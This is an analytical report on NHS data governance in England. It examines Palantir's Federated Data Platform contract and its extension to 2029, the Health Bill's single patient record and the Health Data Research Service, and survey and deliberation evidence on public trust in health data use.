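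Safeguards answer only part of the objection. A patient may accept that Palantir will keep her record safe and still not want the NHS to pay the company £330 million. Preet Kaur Gill, then the health innovation minister, told the committee in June that the NHS could not run procurement on "political preference or opinion". She said that a proven breach of UK or international law would count, but allegations would not. The rule is reasonable for awarding contracts, since companies would sue a minister who excluded them out of dislike. But it gives objectors no way to have their reason considered, and the NHS needs their acceptance.

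MPs also questioned the fairness of the original award. The *Financial Times* had reported links between the consortium and several people who now hold senior NHS posts. Gill said that, as she understood it, none of them had taken part in choosing the supplier.

### Whether the NHS could leave

NHS England says it has guarded against dependence on Palantir with a short committed term and the ability to export its data at any time. It also owns the applications it commissions and the Canonical Data Model, a set of common definitions for things such as a referral or a hospital bed. Other suppliers can offer applications through an online store called the Solution Exchange. Palantir keeps ownership of Foundry, the underlying software.

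At the hearing, Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer of NHS Greater Manchester, compared the FDP to a bank vault where each trust has a safety deposit box. A trust can take the contents away but must leave behind the vault's tools, which it used to build them. By this account, the data would be fairly easy to move, but the working methods staff have developed in Foundry would be much harder to reproduce. Hennessy agreed that the trusts that previously had the weakest IT are most at risk, because they have nothing to go back to. Greater Manchester's ICB built its own system from several companies' products, so it can replace one part without losing the rest.

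Some of the protections are weaker than they look. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, advised MPs to get a guarantee that the data model contains none of Palantir's intellectual property. Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP who has studied the contract, said it gives Palantir all rights in "know-how". NHS England also counts its own trained staff as a safeguard, but its data director, Ayub Bhayat, accepted that job cuts at NHS England and the ICBs would leave fewer trained staff.

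The minister said the NHS was not locked in, and pointed out that the housing ministry had already ended a contract with Palantir. Rob Thompson, the health department's chief digital officer, was more cautious, saying that replacing a supplier takes one to three years and that the NHS would have to stop developing the platform while its replacement caught up. The original procurement had taken more than 15 months.

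Nothing in the contract prevents the NHS from leaving, but nine months before the first term ended, officials could not tell the committee whether a new supplier could be ready in time. Coleman pressed them to decide by the summer so that British companies could prepare bids, but they said the review would report in early autumn. Lock-in is the best supported of the objections, and the NHS's own timetable partly caused it.

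### Counting the benefits

Gill told MPs in June that 139 trusts were using the platform and 170 had signed up, along with 35 ICBs. She said it had helped 100,000 patients have procedures. By late September Palantir was citing 117,000 additional operations and a 14.3% cut in discharge delays for long-stay patients (Stanciuc, 2026, *44,000 object to Palantir’s NHS data platform, the Guardian reports*).

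The adoption rate depends on which trusts are counted. In February ministers said in a written answer, the Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS Trusts* (2026), that they were on track for 85% of all NHS trusts by March. In June Bhayat said that the 85% target applied only to the 134 acute trusts, which treat physical illness, and that 117 of them, or 87%, were using the platform by the end of March. An MP put the total number of trusts at 205, which would make the June figure of 139 equal to 68%.

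Adoption is also weak evidence that hospitals wanted the platform. Thompson treated the number of sign-ups as a sign of demand, but the NHS's planning guidance of October 2025 told trusts they "should" sign up. Ministers expected every trust and ICB to have started using the platform's core products by 2028/29, according to *NHS* (2026), an April written answer from the Department of Health and Social Care. Officials told the committee that this was never a mandate and that they had since told trusts with better local tools to keep them.

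The platform's own effect is harder to establish. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, told MPs that nobody knows what the trusts would have achieved without it. Hospitals were recovering from the pandemic, and many were also introducing other IT systems. Wrigley, citing The BMJ, said that Chelsea and Westminster, the London trust that ministers present as the model, had measured its improvement against the period immediately after the pandemic. Almost any hospital would show improvement against that baseline.

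Hennessy explained that a shorter waiting list does not necessarily mean shorter waits. The software is good at finding people who should no longer be on a list because they have died, have already been treated or no longer need treatment. If a trust removes 100 of these "ghost patients" from a list of 1,000, the list falls by 10%, but the other 900 may wait just as long as before. Correcting the list is useful because staff stop offering appointments to people who do not need them, but other software can do it too.

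The critics' figures have a similar weakness. Foxglove announced in June that a third of the trusts using the tools were doing fewer operations than before they started. A strike or a closed ward can also reduce operations, so this does not show that the platform failed at those trusts, only that adopting it does not guarantee an increase. MPs at the hearing disagreed about the meaning of an 84% figure in that day's *Financial Times*. One cited it as the fall in Chelsea and Westminster's outpatient waiting list, and another as the trust's share of the benefits nationally.

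By July the official figures were in dispute. Hegarty (2026), in the Foxglove article *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*, links to the group's reports that the NHS had admitted its published data did not support some of the claims, and that the statistics watchdog had criticised them. Digital Health's *Pressure mounts from MPs on Palantir’s role in the NHS*, an opinionated account, described NHS England as "desperately rowing back". The government's major projects authority did give the programme a green rating in July 2025, which only 14% of major programmes received. That rating means the programme was on schedule, but it does not show that care improved.

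An independent evaluation should give a better answer. NHS England awarded the work to a team at Imperial College London in February 2026, more than two years after it chose Palantir. Bhayat said that NHS England had planned an evaluation from the start and had assumed nothing about whether the contract would continue. The final report is due in 2029, so ministers made their decision without it.

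For now, Hennessy's reading is the most plausible. A survey of his professional network suggested that the platform helps organisations that relied on spreadsheets and paper, but offers much less to those with good systems. That would be a benefit, but it does not justify the national totals or show that Palantir's software was the best way to achieve it.

### What the National Data Guardian had been told

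Data protection law required NHS England to assess NDIT's risks in advance, and the National Data Guardian and the ICO both reviewed the assessment. According to the assessment, only NHS staff with a legitimate need would see identifiable patient information.

In spring 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers from outside companies also had access. On 3 June the National Data Guardian said her office had not known this, and that she had written to NHS England for an explanation. On 16 June Gill told MPs she was "very sorry". She described the problem as an error in the document and said nobody's access had changed.

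NHS England then disclosed that three Palantir engineers had administrator access to NDIT to maintain it around the clock. On 15 June a further 33 engineers from various suppliers had limited access for particular projects. They could see identifiable records if a technical task required it, though NHS England said this was not routine. Everyone with access had security clearance, and an NHS England team audited the logs monthly. Administrators from outside NHS England also needed a senior official's approval, renewed every three months. NHS England apologised, corrected the assessment and said that it would reduce suppliers' access where it safely could.

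The admission made headlines at the end of July, after the National Data Guardian updated her statement. She reported that NHS England considered the access technically necessary, but said she was "not in a position to independently verify that assessment". She added that the episode showed how quickly people lose confidence when they are surprised by who can see their data, and that NHS data schemes should be run as a "trust project" as well as a technical one.

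The headline of Stan (2026), *NHS England admits it hid Palantir’s access to patient data*, goes further than the evidence. Bhayat said that the NHS England website had stated since January 2024 that authorised supplier staff could have access, which makes deliberate concealment unlikely. Nobody has produced evidence that an engineer looked at records improperly, and most large computer systems need a few administrators who can see everything. But watchdogs rely on the assessment when they advise, and it was wrong about the point that worried the public most. Wrigley also noted that NHS England audits itself.

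Campaigners have also complained about redacted documents. NHS England first published the contract with many pages blacked out, which kept outsiders from checking some of the commercial terms. The redactions in the assessment are less of a concern. Those on the first page of NHS England's *NDIT* (2025) cover the names of the official in charge and the authors, under the usual exemption for personal information, and the mistake about access was in unredacted text.

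### From the April debate to the autumn objections

MPs debated the platform on 16 April 2026, and The BMJ's *Palantir* reports that some called the contract "dreadful" and "shameful". Zubir Ahmed, the minister who replied, defended the platform but said its supplier would be open to question in future.

On 3 June the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published *Rewiring the state* (2026). It called Palantir's growing role across the public sector an "unacceptable point of weakness", as Reuters' *UK lawmakers call Palantir's role in public sector an unacceptable weakness* (2026) reported. The committee said its conclusions did not come from ideology or doubts about the software, according to Dawn's *MPs urge London to end contract with AI firm* (2026). Its main worry was that relying on a few American suppliers could leave public services vulnerable to foreign decisions. It wanted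 ministers to leave the contract in early 2027 and either build a replacement or find another supplier.

The Health and Social Care Committee made the same recommendation for different reasons. Health Tech World's *MPs urge health minister to drop Palantir data platform* (2026) reports that the committee's letter to Gill on 9 July cited disputed benefits, the existence of alternatives and "serious mistrust" of Palantir, which the committee thought could deter patients from sharing information.

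James Frith, the third minister to answer for the platform since April, largely accepted the point about trust. "I am concerned about mistrust of Palantir", he wrote in an August letter to the committee, quoted by Stanciuc. He said that mistrust was also weakening health professionals' support for the platform, and that the government might not achieve its ten-year health plan if patients stopped sharing their data. He put the rise in national data opt-outs when NHS England announced the FDP in 2023 at about 20,000, compared with 60,000 in the four months before his letter.

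Sixty thousand people are about 0.1% of the population, and Frith had no survey of their reasons, but his explanation is plausible because the rise coincided with the April debate and the news about engineers' access. Their opt-outs did not cover the FDP, however. In her June statement, the National Data Guardian explained that the national data opt-out did not apply to the platform, because the NHS was using it only to support care. Her office removed this passage in July, saying that it was outside the statement's scope and might have confused people. The passage is hard to reconcile with NHS England's use of the national instance for planning, although the data there are de-identified and so fall outside the opt-out anyway.

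When a patient opts out in protest at Palantir, her data therefore stays in her hospital's instance of the FDP and is no longer available for medical research. The loss to research is small so far, but it affects people who had no part in choosing the supplier.

On 30 September the *Guardian* reported that the campaign group 38 Degrees had organised more than 44,000 objections to the platform's use of people's records. The objectors relied on article 21 of the UK GDPR, which requires an organisation to stop using someone's data when they object, unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds to continue. NHS England said it would respond as the law required and that suppliers could not use the data for their own purposes. Palantir replied that it handles records only on the NHS's instructions and that the data stay in the UK.

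The objectors face two difficulties. A hospital will probably argue that running its operating theatres safely is a compelling ground for refusing an objection. NHS England controls only the national part of the platform, so it cannot agree to an objection on behalf of a trust. Another group, MedAct, approached the trusts instead, and says that more than 85,000 patients have complained to their hospitals.

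### The missing GP records

The platform mainly holds hospital data. At the June hearing, Labour MP Jen Craft called primary care "a big data blank" in the platform. She cited a *Guardian* report that officials had warned the previous Health Secretary that Palantir's public profile would make it harder to expand the platform and to include GP data locally. When she asked whether this was true, Bhayat accepted that part of the population had feelings about the supplier, and said his team was concentrating on organisations already involved.

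Coleman told the hearing that the chair of four north-west London hospital trusts had proposed extending Palantir's work to GP data, which the contract did not cover. GPs control their own records, so a hospital cannot add them on its own.

Greater Manchester shows that the obstacle does not apply everywhere. Its ICB does not use the FDP, although the area's hospitals use some FDP tools. The ICB's own platform combines hospital, GP and social care records and respects patients' opt-outs. Hennessy said that his colleagues had spent a long time earning "the social licence and public legitimacy" to include the GP data.

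### The extension to 2029

In early November the *Financial Times* reported that the government's review had found it impractical to replace Palantir within the four months left. Hegarty (2026) replied in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract* that Palantir did not need to be replaced that quickly. The contract obliges Palantir to keep supporting the platform for up to 24 months after it ends, while a new supplier takes over.

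Frith announced the decision in the Commons on 16 November. The contract would continue until March 2029, and procurement for its successor would begin in the second half of 2027 and take about 18 months. *UK to end Palantir’s NHS data platform contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that he called the extension "a bridge, not the destination". The new tender will emphasise open standards and give British technology more room, but foreign companies can bid, and Frith did not say whether Palantir would be one of them. According to EveryDoctor's *Palantir and the NHS*, the government's reason for the delay was continuity of care.

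Campaigners disagreed about what they had won. Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026) announced that the contract "will end" and that ministers were looking for British firms to replace Palantir. This was more than Frith had promised. Hegarty called the decision progress but warned that it gave Palantir two more years of public money. He said Palantir's chief lobbyist had written to MPs that morning to explain how the company would use the time to compete for future contracts. Palantir called the extension "good news for patients and for the NHS" and promised to invest more in Britain.

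If procurement starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the NHS will choose a supplier in about January 2029, leaving less than three months to move well over 100 trusts before the contract ends. If it starts in December, the choice will come after the contract has ended. The NHS would then probably need the 24 months of support that Hegarty described, and Palantir could still be working on the platform in March 2031, the last date in the original contract. Ministers could avoid this by preparing early, and Good Law Project says that the transition begins in January. Imperial's final report will arrive too late to influence the tender's requirements.

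### What mistrust changed

Without the opposition, ministers would probably have extended the contract with little discussion. In its October 2025 guidance, NHS England said it expected every trust to be using the platform by 2028/29, which suggests it was not preparing to change supplier. Because of the opposition, the extension became the final one, at least on paper, and Palantir lost its options for 2029 to 2031. Mistrust was not the only cause. The science committee based its argument on dependence on American companies, and Frith gave over-dependence on one supplier as a reason for the new tender. A less controversial American company might have faced the same demand, though probably from fewer people.

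Mistrust also led to smaller corrections. Letters from the public to the National Data Guardian helped reveal how many engineers had access, and NHS England rewrote its assessment and began to reduce the number.

Public opposition did not remove Palantir in 2027, and there is little sign that it slowed adoption by hospitals. The main difference from care.data and GPDPR is that those programmes needed GPs to cooperate, whereas the FDP uses records that hospitals already hold, mostly for direct care, and patients cannot easily take theirs out. A lack of public trust was therefore not enough to stop the use of hospital data. By the time opposition was strongest, hospitals were using the platform every day, and ending the contract would have disrupted a working system.

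Palantir's role may be why GPs refuse to share their data with the platform. The officials' warning to the Health Secretary suggests this, as does Greater Manchester, which has connected GP records to a platform without Palantir under the same national law. The comparison is imperfect, because Greater Manchester's NHS bodies have worked together for longer than most and had better technology to begin with. If the next supplier is less controversial and GPs still refuse, Palantir will have been only part of the reason.

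## The single patient record and the Health Data Research Service, 2024 to 2026

GP records have mostly stayed out of the FDP because each practice controls its own. The Health Bill, which ministers introduced on 14 May 2026, would let the Health Secretary order practices to supply data to a different system, a single patient record for everyone in England. The government is also setting up the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) to give researchers faster access to NHS data. Although the record is for direct care and HDRS is for secondary use, both depend on GP records, so a protest against one could harm the other.

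### What the record would hold and who would see it

The record would combine GP, hospital and social care data. Pulse's *GP leaders warn Health Bill gives ministers sweeping powers over patient data* lists diagnoses, measurements such as blood pressure, scans, prescriptions and important contacts with the NHS as contents of the record. The government's fact sheet, *Health Bill* (2026), gives the example of an invented patient, Leila, who develops diabetes in pregnancy and has a history of anxiety. Her GP, midwife and consultant would all see the same blood sugar readings and notes, so she would not have to repeat her history at each appointment.

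Many areas already have shared care records that do some of this, but these stop at regional boundaries and patients cannot open them. The new record would connect them, along with GP and hospital systems, which would remain in use. The government wants clinicians to have better access to the records of at least 80% of patients by March 2027. From 2028 every patient should be able to see a core set of data in the NHS App. Maternity and frailty services come first, followed by others such as cancer and mental health, and the full record is due by 2030.

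The Bill leaves most of the detail to regulations. These could open the record to patients, to people providing health or social care in England, to care providers elsewhere in the British Islands, and to people acting for a patient, such as a carer. *The Single Patient Record* (2026), a guide by the law firm Hill Dickinson, notes that which data to share and which organisations must share it will be decided later. Ministers must consult before making the regulations, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them. Parliament can normally only accept or reject such regulations whole, so a member who objected to one access rule could vote against it only by voting against all of them.

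A national record would also let more staff look up people they are not treating. medConfidential's *Second Reading of the Health Bill* quotes an MP whose constituent had lost a relative to murder and learned that NHS workers had seen the victims' records, which the constituent called "repugnant voyeurism". The minister told the Commons committee on 2 July that access would depend on a person's role, and that the system would log who had opened a record. Such a log helps to catch staff who open records without good reason, but only after they have read them.

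According to the fact sheet, the Bill creates no new legal route for using the record's data in research and planning. Organisations will need a separate legal basis, such as approval under the COPI regulations. The fact sheet also says the data "will be available for uses which benefit everyone, such as planning and research". The two statements are compatible in law, but the second makes it harder to present the record as a tool for direct care alone.

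Another part of the Bill lists the grounds on which the Health Secretary may disclose personal information from "an information system". These include helping with research, investigating a crime in any country, and disclosure that is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Pulse reported that these grounds would apply to the single patient record. But the clause does not name the record, and the 2012 Act uses "information system" to mean national collections such as GDPPR, so the list may cover only those. If the record did count as an information system, the government's assurance about research would be wrong. The Bill could be amended to make clear whether it does.

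### From the practice to the minister

The national body can already override a practice's control of its records by ordering a collection under the 2012 Act, as it did for GDPPR. The Bill would extend compulsion to everyday care, and the Health Secretary, the Care Quality Commission or a special health authority could fine organisations that did not comply. An organisation facing a fine would have the right to make its case and appeal to a tribunal.

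Leiu's *Health Bill*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, points out that the Bill's explanatory notes also allow for orders to private providers and IT suppliers. This could matter more than the fines, because if ministers could order the GP software companies, TPP and EMIS, to supply the data, a practice's refusal would no longer stop the transfer.

GPs would remain the controllers of the records in their own systems, but the Bill does not name a controller for the combined record. Understanding Patient Data explains that who controls it may depend on the design. If the record only fetches information from local systems when a clinician asks, the organisations that hold the data could share control. If the government stores a central copy, control would more naturally pass to whoever runs it. NHS England had expected to be the controller, but another government fact sheet, also called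 *Health Bill* (2026), confirms that its data functions will move to the Health Secretary. The Health Secretary, who writes the rules on access, could then also compel the supply of data, fine those who refuse and control the combined record.

Pulse reported that the department's impact assessment, dated 6 January 2026, justified the new powers partly by the public controversies over two earlier GP databases. If these were care.data and GPDPR, the reasoning is weak. Both schemes already had a power in the 2012 Act that obliged practices to take part, and doctors and patients objected anyway. New powers would instead help organisations that are willing to share data but worried that they might break the law.

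The Commons debated the Bill on 1 June. A committee of MPs examined it from 16 June to 16 July and received 146 written submissions, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026). The Commons was due to complete its remaining stages on 7 and 8 September, and the Lords took up the Bill in October. On 1 December PoliticsHome was still publishing calls for the Bill to include patients' rights and open standards.

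### What doctors and watchdogs asked for

None of the main critics opposes better sharing of records for treatment. The BMA thought the idea "may sound promising" but told Pulse that ministers had not involved its GP committee in deciding what form the record would take, who would see it or which company would run it. The BMA said it was irresponsible to press ahead with so many questions unanswered. Katie Bramall, who chairs the committee, said that the Lords would stop the plan and that GPs would support them. The RCGP's president, Victoria Tzortziou Brown, was "encouraged" by the effort to modernise but wanted careful evaluation and strong protection for confidentiality.

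The National Data Guardian made the most precise objection. The Bill allows regulations to provide that using information "does not breach any obligation of confidence" if the use follows the regulations. Byrne warned that lifting the duty "wholesale" could erode confidentiality between patients and the people who treat them. According to Eden Openly, she proposed a narrower rule, modelled on section 259 of the 2012 Act, that would protect a GP who sends information into the record but keep the ordinary duty of confidentiality for everyone who later opens or reuses it.

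If a clinic with no part in a patient's care read that the patient had HIV, the patient could argue under Byrne's version that the clinic had breached confidence. Under the Bill, that argument would fail if the regulations allowed the clinic access. The patient could still rely on data protection and human rights law, but those routes are slow and may cost money.

medConfidential asked for more. In medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026), published six days after the Bill, the group proposed an opening line stating that the record exists "to process patient information for patient care". It also wants a right to opt out written into the law. Its policy lead, Sam Smith, told Pulse that the record would run on the FDP and that hospital staff would be able to write entries into a GP's notes. The fact sheet says that the government has not chosen suppliers and that none will dominate. Phil Koczan,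 a GP who advises NHS England, wrote that the aim was to connect GP systems, not to copy every record into "one giant central database". Smith's claim about the FDP is therefore a prediction.

Responses from outside the profession were warmer. The Health Foundation's *Four questions for the single patient record* (2026) called the ambition good and noted that nearly every major NHS digital strategy since 2002 had the same aim. Healthwatch England's *The Health Bill* (2026) welcomed the record but expected that winning public confidence would be difficult. The Bill would move the functions of Healthwatch England, which criticised care.data in 2014, into the health department.

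### A research service with a limited life

HDRS grew out of researchers' long-standing complaint, which Goldacre shared, about overlapping approvals. In November 2024 a review by Cathie Sudlow, then HDR UK's chief scientist, recommended a national health data service for England. The government and Wellcome, a charity that funds health research, announced HDRS in April 2025. They promised a single secure point of access to national datasets and up to £600 million, including up to £100 million from Wellcome. HDRS is separate from HDR UK, the institute involved in Foresight.

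By December 2026 the service had announced £7.2 million for eleven projects using NHS data, an average of about £650,000 each (HDRS, *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments*, 2026). The total is little more than 1% of the service's promised budget.

medConfidential points out that HDRS has funding for only five years. Partner organisations may hesitate to reorganise their approvals around a body that could close, and patients need to know who would keep its promises if it did, since a budget cut left those made about GPDPR unmet.

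GP data is the harder problem, because a single application form saves researchers time but does not give them records that practices control. In March 2026 the government said that national and regional bodies should decide on access to all NHS data for secondary use. This would take decisions about research use away from GPs, whereas the Health Bill concerns direct care. The statement is therefore at least as important to HDRS as the Bill, and the larger argument about GP control may be still to come.

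Research interests have supported the record with conditions. One of the statements published with the government's announcement, *Better patient care as NHS set to introduce single patient record*, described a "significant opportunity" for clinical research but called for clear safeguards and transparent rules on who could use the data and why. It also praised ministers for putting the plan before Parliament, "unlike previous NHS data sharing plans". That comparison is only partly accurate, because care.data relied on an Act of Parliament, although MPs had not debated the scheme itself during the Act's passage.

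### Which lessons reached the Bill

The table gives the position on the single patient record when the Commons committee finished its work in July 2026.

| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Consultation, then a vote in both Houses, on the regulations | In the Bill |
| A separate legal basis for research and planning | In the Bill |
| A duty on ministers to consider "adequate safeguards" | In the Bill, but undefined |
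| Access limited by role, with a log of who opened a record | Promised |
| Power for clinicians to hide very sensitive details | Promised |
| Several suppliers, with none dominant | Promised |
| A right to opt out of sharing for direct care | Undecided |
| A named controller for the combined record | Undecided |
| A right for patients to see who has opened their record | Not in the Bill |
| Published proof of benefit before the record expands | Not in the Bill |

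Courts can consult a minister's promise in committee when the wording of an Act is ambiguous, but they cannot use it to add an audit log that the Act never mentions, and a later minister could drop the idea. Beyond the Vote's *Health Bill (Fourteenth sitting)* describes the committee's 9 July debate on a proposed Health Data Charter, in which the Conservative MP Gregory Stafford argued that public trust must be the foundation of any health data policy. The charter's supporters did not press it to a vote.

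Patients had six weeks to respond to GPDPR, but they will have had about two years between the Bill and the first national records in 2028, which is a clear improvement. However, the Bill does not require anyone to write to each patient, and clinicians are due to gain wider access to existing shared records by March 2027, well before most people will have heard of the plan. HDRS has no upload date for patients to miss, but they may still be surprised by who uses it, as they were by Foresight.

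The BMA has said it will remind concerned patients of their right to use the national data opt-out. Opting out would not keep them out of a record used for their own care, but it would reduce the data available for research, including through the HDRS. The protests over Palantir had the same effect. A separate opt-out for direct care would let patients refuse the record without withdrawing their data from research. The government is still considering one, but a doctor in an emergency may need information that the patient has hidden.

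The Bill does not bar companies from applying for the record's data, and they will face the same legal tests as universities. The rules for care.data did not bar them either. HDRS raises the question of commercial access more directly, because ministers have promoted the service as a way to help the life sciences industry as well as patients. A similar economic aim drew suspicion to care.data. Publishing each company's project and terms before the project starts would address some of such suspicion.

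As under care.data, the law would compel GPs to share what patients have told them. Patients often expect their own practice to explain how the NHS uses their data, even when national bodies have made the decision. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, told Pulse that practices could be liable for other organisations' mistakes. The lesson about GPs' role has been learned least. A joint group like the one that let the BMA and the RCGP comment on uses of GDPPR would be a modest start, provided that officials consulted it.

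Starting the single patient record with maternity and frailty care lets the government measure whether a shared record makes care safer. But the rollout schedule already sets dates for later services, and the Bill does not make them depend on results from the first two. In its briefing *The Single Patient Record* (2026), Understanding Patient Data asked MPs to test how ministers would authorise later expansions. Research benefits take longer to appear, and the eleven HDRS projects are unlikely to supply much evidence of benefit in the service's first few years.

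### Should control move to the centre?

Patient safety is the best reason to compel sharing. The fact sheet cites a 2025 inquiry into 611 women who died during pregnancy or in the following year. Poor communication between services often left staff without critical information, and was a significant factor in nearly half of the deaths. A shared record would not have saved all those women, because staff can also overlook information they have. But the findings are a strong reason not to let each local organisation decide whether a midwife can see a medical history, and two decades of voluntary schemes have not produced a national system.

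Thousands of small practices now interpret confidentiality law for themselves, often without a specialist, and some refuse requests that the law allows. One national controller could employ experts and answer to Parliament. Patients can vote out a government but have little say over the partners in a GP practice. A single national decision would also replace many local ones, which could save months on a rare-disease study that needs records from across the country.

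Opponents argue that GPs have acted as an independent check where official checks were weak. GPs' objections led to new conditions for GPDPR and a pause in Foresight. Sana Ali, a trainee GP, worries in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026) about control passing "from clinicians to politicians".

GPs are not impartial, however, because they have a financial interest in avoiding extra work and legal liability. Understanding Patient Data warns that disputes over their contract could become mixed up with the argument about the record. The BMA may consider collective action on data sharing. Gordon Gancz, the Oxford GP who threatened to opt all his patients out of care.data, wrote under the Pulse article that he had been warned he could lose his NHS contract. He wants the new record to include only people who opt in, which would leave out many of the frail patients it is meant to help.

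Doctors worry most that some patients will tell their GP less if they think hundreds of strangers can read it. The National AIDS Trust told MPs that one in 14 people with HIV had avoided health care because of stigma. That figure shows that fear of exposure changes behaviour, but it does not measure the effect of a shared record, and some patients would probably be more open with a hospital that already knew their history. Hidden gaps in a record are a danger to patients because a doctor who thinks the record is complete may not ask for the missing information.

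These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The case for safer care justifies compelling organisations to send information to the record. It does not require ministers to lift confidentiality from every later use, or settle who should control the combined data or decide on research. Byrne's narrower rule would still compel organisations to share information, but would keep the duty of confidentiality for anyone who opened the record. The government's case for safer care does not establish a need for the broader power.

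## What surveys, public deliberations and opt-outs show

Both supporters and critics of the government's data plans can point to polls that favour their view. In May 2026, 53% of people in a national poll supported a single joined-up NHS patient record (Understanding Patient Data, 2026). In July, 76% of the 2,097 adults YouGov polled for the campaign group Eko said it was unacceptable for American technology firms to handle patients' medical data for the NHS. A person could easily give both answers, because the first question described a benefit and the second a supplier.

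### Five recent surveys

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) ran the largest survey, writing to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses. DSIT (2026) reports answers from 30,698 adults. About four in five adults at those addresses did not take part, so people who care about technology may be over-represented. DSIT's older tracker, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), surveyed 4,947 people online and a smaller group with very little digital experience by telephone.

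The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) draws on responses from 8,000 people, nearly all of whom answered online. NHS England's *Public attitudes to data in the NHS and social care* covers about 2,200 people. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* has the smallest sample, but its polls are the most recent and the only ones with questions about opt-outs.

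| Survey | People and dates | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding Patient Data | 1,279 UK adults, 14–18 May 2026 | Are you comfortable with the use of your own health data? | Yes 40%, depends on the situation 49%, no 11% |
| DSIT, engagement survey | 30,698 UK adults, November 2025 to March 2026 | Do you trust these organisations to keep personal data safe? | NHS 73%, government departments 60%, big technology companies 35%, social media companies 18% |
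| Health Foundation | 8,000 UK adults, July to October 2025 | Do you support the use of AI in patient care? | Yes 54%, no 33% |
| DSIT, tracker | 4,947 UK adults online, July and August 2024 | Do you trust these organisations to act in your best interest? | NHS 85%, academic researchers 76%, government 38% |
| NHS England | About 2,200 people, published 2024 | Are you happy for the NHS to use your data if it helps improve the care of others? | Agree 89%, disagree 11% |

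The answers a survey offers can change its results considerably. NHS England reported that 83% of people trusted the NHS to keep their data secure, while Understanding Patient Data reported that 52% were confident in the NHS's protections. NHS England's respondents had to agree or disagree, whereas Understanding Patient Data let people say they were unsure, and 27% did. About a fifth gave a negative answer in each survey, so most people without a firm view seem to have chosen "agree" when they couldn't say they were unsure.

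Comparisons over time are more reliable when the question stays the same. Understanding Patient Data's figure fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52%, a larger drop than chance would explain. In DSIT's tracker, general trust in the NHS fell from 89% in 2021 to 85% in 2023 and then held steady.

### How much the user, the purpose and the safeguards matter

DSIT compared these three influences in its 2024 tracker. Each person saw pairs of invented data-sharing arrangements and picked the one they preferred from each pair. Every arrangement specified the organisation that held the data, the organisation that would receive it, the purpose and a safeguard. The researchers varied these details across thousands of choices to estimate how much each one affected people's preferences.

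The two organisations involved accounted for over 70% of people's preferences, the safeguard for 15% and the purpose for 12%. People liked arrangements involving the NHS most and those involving big technology companies least, especially when the company received the data. Half the participants believed the data were anonymous and half believed they were identifiable, but this made almost no difference except where schools were involved.

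The experiment probably exaggerates the importance of the organisation. Participants could not refuse to share their data, so the experiment measured which arrangement they disliked least. The purposes were also vague, such as helping an organisation to "measure the quality of their work", because each one had to make sense for a school as well as a hospital. A specific purpose, such as finding a treatment for childhood leukaemia, might have influenced participants more.

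Other surveys confirm that support depends on who uses the data. Understanding Patient Data found 47% support for NHS partnerships with research organisations, 46% for universities, 44% for charities and 35% for technology companies. Support for the partnership with Palantir was also 35%, perhaps because only a third of people remembered seeing any news about the company. NHS England found more support with a question that mentioned a benefit and did not name a company. It asked whether people were happy for the NHS to work with companies "to improve care", and 73% agreed, although only 24% agreed strongly.

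Support in these surveys also varied with the purpose. NHS England found that 67% of people were very comfortable with the use of their data to improve their own care, and 42% with its use for research. In Understanding Patient Data's poll, 45% supported the use of patient data for research and 35% supported its use to develop AI and digital tools. The Health Foundation found more support for AI in administration, such as sending letters (66%), than in patient care (54%).

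The Health Foundation also tested the effect of human checking, the safeguard people most often want for AI. It told half its sample that staff would check an AI system's decisions, and the other half that no check was planned. Of those told staff would check, 50% were happy for AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% were not. Support was much lower without the check, most of all for diagnosis and treatment. Asked to choose, 70% preferred a human check to getting test results as fast as possible, and 72% preferred strong evidence that a tool works to having it quickly.

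This is compatible with DSIT's finding that safeguards matter little, because the two studies tested different kinds of safeguard. DSIT's protected the data, while the Health Foundation's protected the patient from a wrong decision, which is easier to picture. Among DSIT's safeguards, giving the public a say over some uses of the data made an arrangement slightly more popular. Trusted research environments made it slightly less popular when the data were anonymous and had no effect when they were identifiable. The NHS has good technical reasons to build these environments, but it should not expect them alone to win over many people.

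Attitudes also vary between groups. The Health Foundation found that 38% of people expected AI to improve the quality of care, compared with only 22% of those in the lowest of six social grades, which includes casual workers and people who depend on benefits. Women and people under 25 were also less positive. NHS staff were much more supportive than the public, and 80% of them supported AI in patient care.

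### What people conclude after discussion

Most people who answer a poll have given the subject little thought. In a 2023 survey for the Health Foundation, 61% said they knew very little or nothing about how the NHS uses data. Citizens' juries and similar workshops address this by giving a small group information, experts to question and time to argue. They show what people might think if they knew more, but the groups are too small to show how many people hold each view.

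In early 2024 NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care hired Thinks Insight & Strategy, a research agency, to run a series of public deliberations. NHS England's *Cohort 1* (2025) gives the first group's recommendations on who should have access to data and on what principles, but warns that they are not government policy. Officials can therefore ignore them, as they could a poll. The next group strongly supported linking GP records with hospital records, according to Understanding Patient Data.

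A later group considered linking health records with records on benefits, education and immigration status. DARE UK's *NHS England Engagement Series* describes a national survey, 18 hours of workshops and separate sessions with marginalised groups. It reports that public support was "never unconditional".

Deliberation on health AI has produced much the same answers as polling. In March and April 2026 Ipsos held workshops for the Health Foundation with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes, Cardiff and online. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, participants wanted an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time. They saw speed as a benefit to pursue once accuracy and human oversight were in place. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026) combined the workshops with the Health Foundation's polling in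 *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* and concluded that most people support health AI provided the safeguards are strong.

There is less evidence on training AI with patient records, the question that Foresight raised. DARE UK's *A pilot public dialogue* describes three workshops with 22 people in Balsall Heath, a district of Birmingham, in autumn 2025. The participants were optimistic about the public benefits of AI trained on sensitive data, but had reservations. A group this small can show which questions people ask, but it is weak evidence of how the country would react to another Foresight.

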